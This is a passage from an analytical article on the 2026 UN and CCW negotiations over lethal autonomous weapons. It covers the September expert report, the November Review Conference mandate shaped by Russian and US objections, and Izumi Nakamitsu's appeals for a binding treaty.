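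The case for a UN forum had meanwhile become a little stronger, because the REAIM summits were losing support. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Kenya nevertheless announced at the June meeting that it would host a fourth summit in April 2027.

### Objections to "responsible" AI

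Some campaigners distrust the vocabulary that Nakamitsu and the REAIM summits share. Chantal Joris of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 attended the Geneva exchanges with Ilia Siatitsa and Tomaso Falchetta of Privacy International. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026), they write that there have been many initiatives on "responsible" and "ethical" military AI, and they see "a real risk that governance discussions lose sight" of binding human rights law. In their view, ethical principles "cannot substitute for the application of law".

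Their main example is data. A system that picks out suspects may depend on face scans and movement records gathered through mass surveillance. According to Joris and colleagues, delegates mostly treated such data as a neutral technical input and did not ask whether anyone had the right to collect it. Delegates also paid little attention to companies, and most of the large technology firms that supply armed forces took no active part. UNODA's agenda included a question on the private sector's role and a speaker from Microsoft, but the discussion stayed mainly with governments.

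A related worry is that talk of responsible use makes military AI seem normal and draws attention away from a ban on autonomous weapons. The REAIM blueprint gives this some support, since it lists AI's military benefits and says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development. Diplomats also have limited time, and small delegations already struggle to cover all the UN's working groups.

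The usual reply is that the wider talks add to those on autonomous weapons rather than replace them. Joris and colleagues accept that this was the intention and welcome the broader discussion. At the meeting where it adopted resolution 80/58, the Assembly also adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. Defenders of responsibility by design would add that it includes legal compliance, as Nakamitsu said in October. At the same event, Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute said that responsibility had to be a deliberate choice, according to HCSS.

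This answers the fear about a ban fairly well, but the complaint about human rights less well. Nakamitsu's October speech mentions human rights only once, in the summary of the Commission's red lines. Joris and colleagues think this is partly because a meeting convened by a disarmament office naturally centres on weapons and the law of war.

### Autumn 2026

Nakamitsu discussed the subject again in an interview on 21 September 2026, which Newsweek Japan published on 13 October as *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?"). The magazine's introduction describes her as deeply alarmed that AI is advancing so quickly while rivalry between the great powers makes the world less secure. It also mentions AI agents, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but as the reporter's background rather than Nakamitsu's forecast.

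A week later, the UN was launching an initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). It aimed to address fears about the threat the technology could pose to humanity.

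## What happened to the 2026 treaty deadline, and how did Nakamitsu judge the result?

Guterres had given states until the end of 2026 to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons, but when the year began they had not yet agreed to negotiate one. The expert group had two sessions left before the CCW's Review Conference in November, which would decide what to do with the results.

Nakamitsu sent the group a video message on 2 March. UNODA's one-sentence notice, *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026), gives the date and audience but mentions no request to states, so it does not show how hard she was pressing them that spring.

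In den Bosch, the group's chair, wanted delegates to finish their draft and leave the question of a treaty to the Review Conference. He told them that he would "adhere strictly to the mandate" and keep later arrangements out of the report, according to a United Nations transcript. According to another United Nations transcript, he told the final session that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more".

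### The September report

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises the agreed elements. They cover lethal weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. They exclude a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. So a weapon whose operator approved only an area and a type of target seems to count as autonomous.

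A weapon is not illegal just because it counts as autonomous. The elements call on states to keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, set suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. People remain responsible for using the weapon.

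In den Bosch presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference and called it "a monumental result". In the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, several supporters of a treaty were less pleased. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on exercising human judgment and control. France had a narrower list of gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

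France and the ICRC disagreed about how badly this weakened the text. France thought the report still contained clear prohibitions. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC wrote in a paper for the conference that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. Both could be right if France meant prohibitions that already exist. The ICRC also pointed out that a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was not in the final text.

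According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not "fully reflect the breadth of progress" in the group but was good enough to start negotiations. Austria also wanted to negotiate from it, despite its complaints. Supporters of a treaty cared less about the cuts than about what states would decide in November.

### "I urge you to seize this opportunity"

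Nakamitsu addressed the same preparatory committee by video at its opening. She asked delegates for "ambition and a sense of urgency" and for the political leadership to establish "effective international guardrails", according to the United Nations transcript. Guardrails could include voluntary guidelines, but she then cited a joint statement by Guterres and the ICRC's president that the Review Conference offered "the clearest path available" for states to move to negotiating a legally binding instrument, and added, "I urge you to seize this opportunity."

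The argument came from Guterres and the ICRC, but Nakamitsu used the first person to urge governments to start negotiations. This was firmer than the "we hope" of the 2024 magazine interview, and she was now addressing those who would make the decision. She gave no date for finishing and did not discuss what a treaty should ban. By then, states had no realistic chance of concluding one in 2026, and Austria described the renewed appeal from Guterres and the ICRC as a call to conclude "as soon as possible".

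In an early sign of trouble over procedure, Russia accepted the committee's rules only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would keep to their specialist subjects and not accuse states. Otherwise, its delegate said, the decision confirming the rules would be "null and void". Russia also wanted states to settle the matter before November.

### What Russia and the United States wanted

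Russia told the committee that existing international law fully applied to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It also called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. Russia can therefore accept human control, Nakamitsu's most frequent demand, without accepting a treaty.

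The United States praised the September report, especially its description of the weapons and its paragraphs on human control. It said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applied. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that a non-binding document would be best, because states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. 日本時事新聞 reports that the US also said in the paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The US proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029.

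The flexibility argument has some force, since a treaty written around today's drones could become outdated. But a treaty can set general duties and leave technical detail to guidelines, and Switzerland had told the committee it was open to a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. The American argument supports such a mixture better than it supports rejecting all binding rules.

Most states disagreed with both countries. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. They wanted states to deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing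 them all again first.

### The conference, 16–21 November

Guterres opened the conference with a video message on Monday 16 November. He urged states to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), a repost of a UN News story. He also asked them to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons".

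Russia then held up the proceedings by objecting to the agenda, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. NPR does not give the reason, but the objection may have been connected with Russia's September complaint about non-governmental organisations. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not carry out the formal review of the convention for which the conference is named.

The talks on autonomous weapons went ahead anyway. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Magnus Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a dozen states backed the seven countries' one-year deadline, while a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

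Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, and he clearly wanted a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and he relays some of it second-hand. His account is nevertheless the most detailed one of how the text changed:

- **Thursday evening:** The main parts of the 2028 plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
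- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- **Friday night:** Supporters of a treaty gave up the framework protocol for an ordinary protocol, and then for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
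- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres had asked for on Monday had disappeared.

Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators announced the compromise at 4:30, according to NPR.

### What states agreed

According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the final document that UNODA posted as adopted (CCW/CONF.VII/11), states endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument, by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed.

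The group will report to the CCW parties' annual meeting in 2028 and is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The table compares this outcome with the proposed plans.

| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Formal meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
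| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Majority plan in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The 2028 date comes from the majority's plan, and the number of meeting days matches the American plan. States chose neither side's position on legal status, but leaving the question open suits opponents of binding rules better, because there will be no such rules unless states agree.

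### Half full or half empty?

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged a "glass half full or half empty" situation, citing Guterres's hopes for a binding deal in 2026. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), quotes only those two phrases, so it is hard to tell whether she meant that the mandate itself was an achievement or that agreeing on anything was an achievement for a conference without an agenda. Some negotiators made the second argument to NPR, saying the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

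The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to begin negotiating immediately and called the result a missed opportunity, though it thought the large majority in favour was a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Løvold said Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, "a non-committal process" in which either could veto any move towards binding rules.

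There is a reasonable case for the half-full reading. Under the previous mandate, which UNODA (2025) reproduces, the group only had to produce a set of elements of an instrument. Now it has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three, although the United States had wanted much longer. It must also address the question of a binding protocol, which the chair had kept out of the September report.

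The group needed 30 days of formal meetings to agree on the elements, and it will have only 20 to write a full text and settle its legal status. In September, the United States said that the work would "almost certainly" need more annual sessions.

The bigger problem is the consensus rule, which lets a single state reject wording in the expert group or refuse to let its report recommend a protocol. If the report does recommend one, the same state can object again when the parties meet. It could also accept the whole text on condition that it stays voluntary. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in November, and nothing in the mandate gives it a new reason to accept a binding protocol in 2028.

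In September, Nakamitsu had urged states to use the conference to move to negotiations on a binding instrument. They did not, so by that standard the result was closer to failure than success. Calling it a "significant achievement" makes sense only by a lower standard, such as keeping the major military powers in the talks. Nakamitsu's office also has to support those talks for the next two years, which is a reason not to dismiss them in public.

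The harm from waiting is harder to judge. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said after the conference that these weapons were already killing civilians. ABC News was more cautious. It reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. If the activists are right, two more years could make a large difference, because armies are less likely to give up weapons they already rely on.

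### Taking the talks elsewhere

In the same statement, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. The obvious choice is the General Assembly, where a majority could open treaty negotiations despite Russian and American objections.

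In September, Panama had suggested another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to agree on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 that were ready to negotiate, so there might be just enough support. But the conference would still be held under the convention and might have to adopt its text by consensus.

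Opposition to moving the talks out of the CCW goes beyond the states that oppose a treaty. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that splitting the talks among several forums would deepen divisions. India did not want parallel sets of rules, and Russia called discussion elsewhere "counterproductive". The main worry is that a treaty made without the leading military powers would bind only countries that are less likely to build the weapons.

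That worry applies to a CCW protocol too, since it binds only the states that join it. Russia and the United States could help write one and then stay out. The CCW offers a text that they have helped write and might therefore follow, but it also lets them block it. That was a reasonable compromise while agreement seemed possible. It looks worse after November, though a treaty written elsewhere would still need some way to influence the countries that refused to join.

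Nakamitsu does not appear to have taken a public position on leaving the CCW. In a September message to the convention's own members, she called it a "uniquely important instrument". In the 2024 interview she supported wider discussions in New York but expected the Geneva group to do the negotiating.
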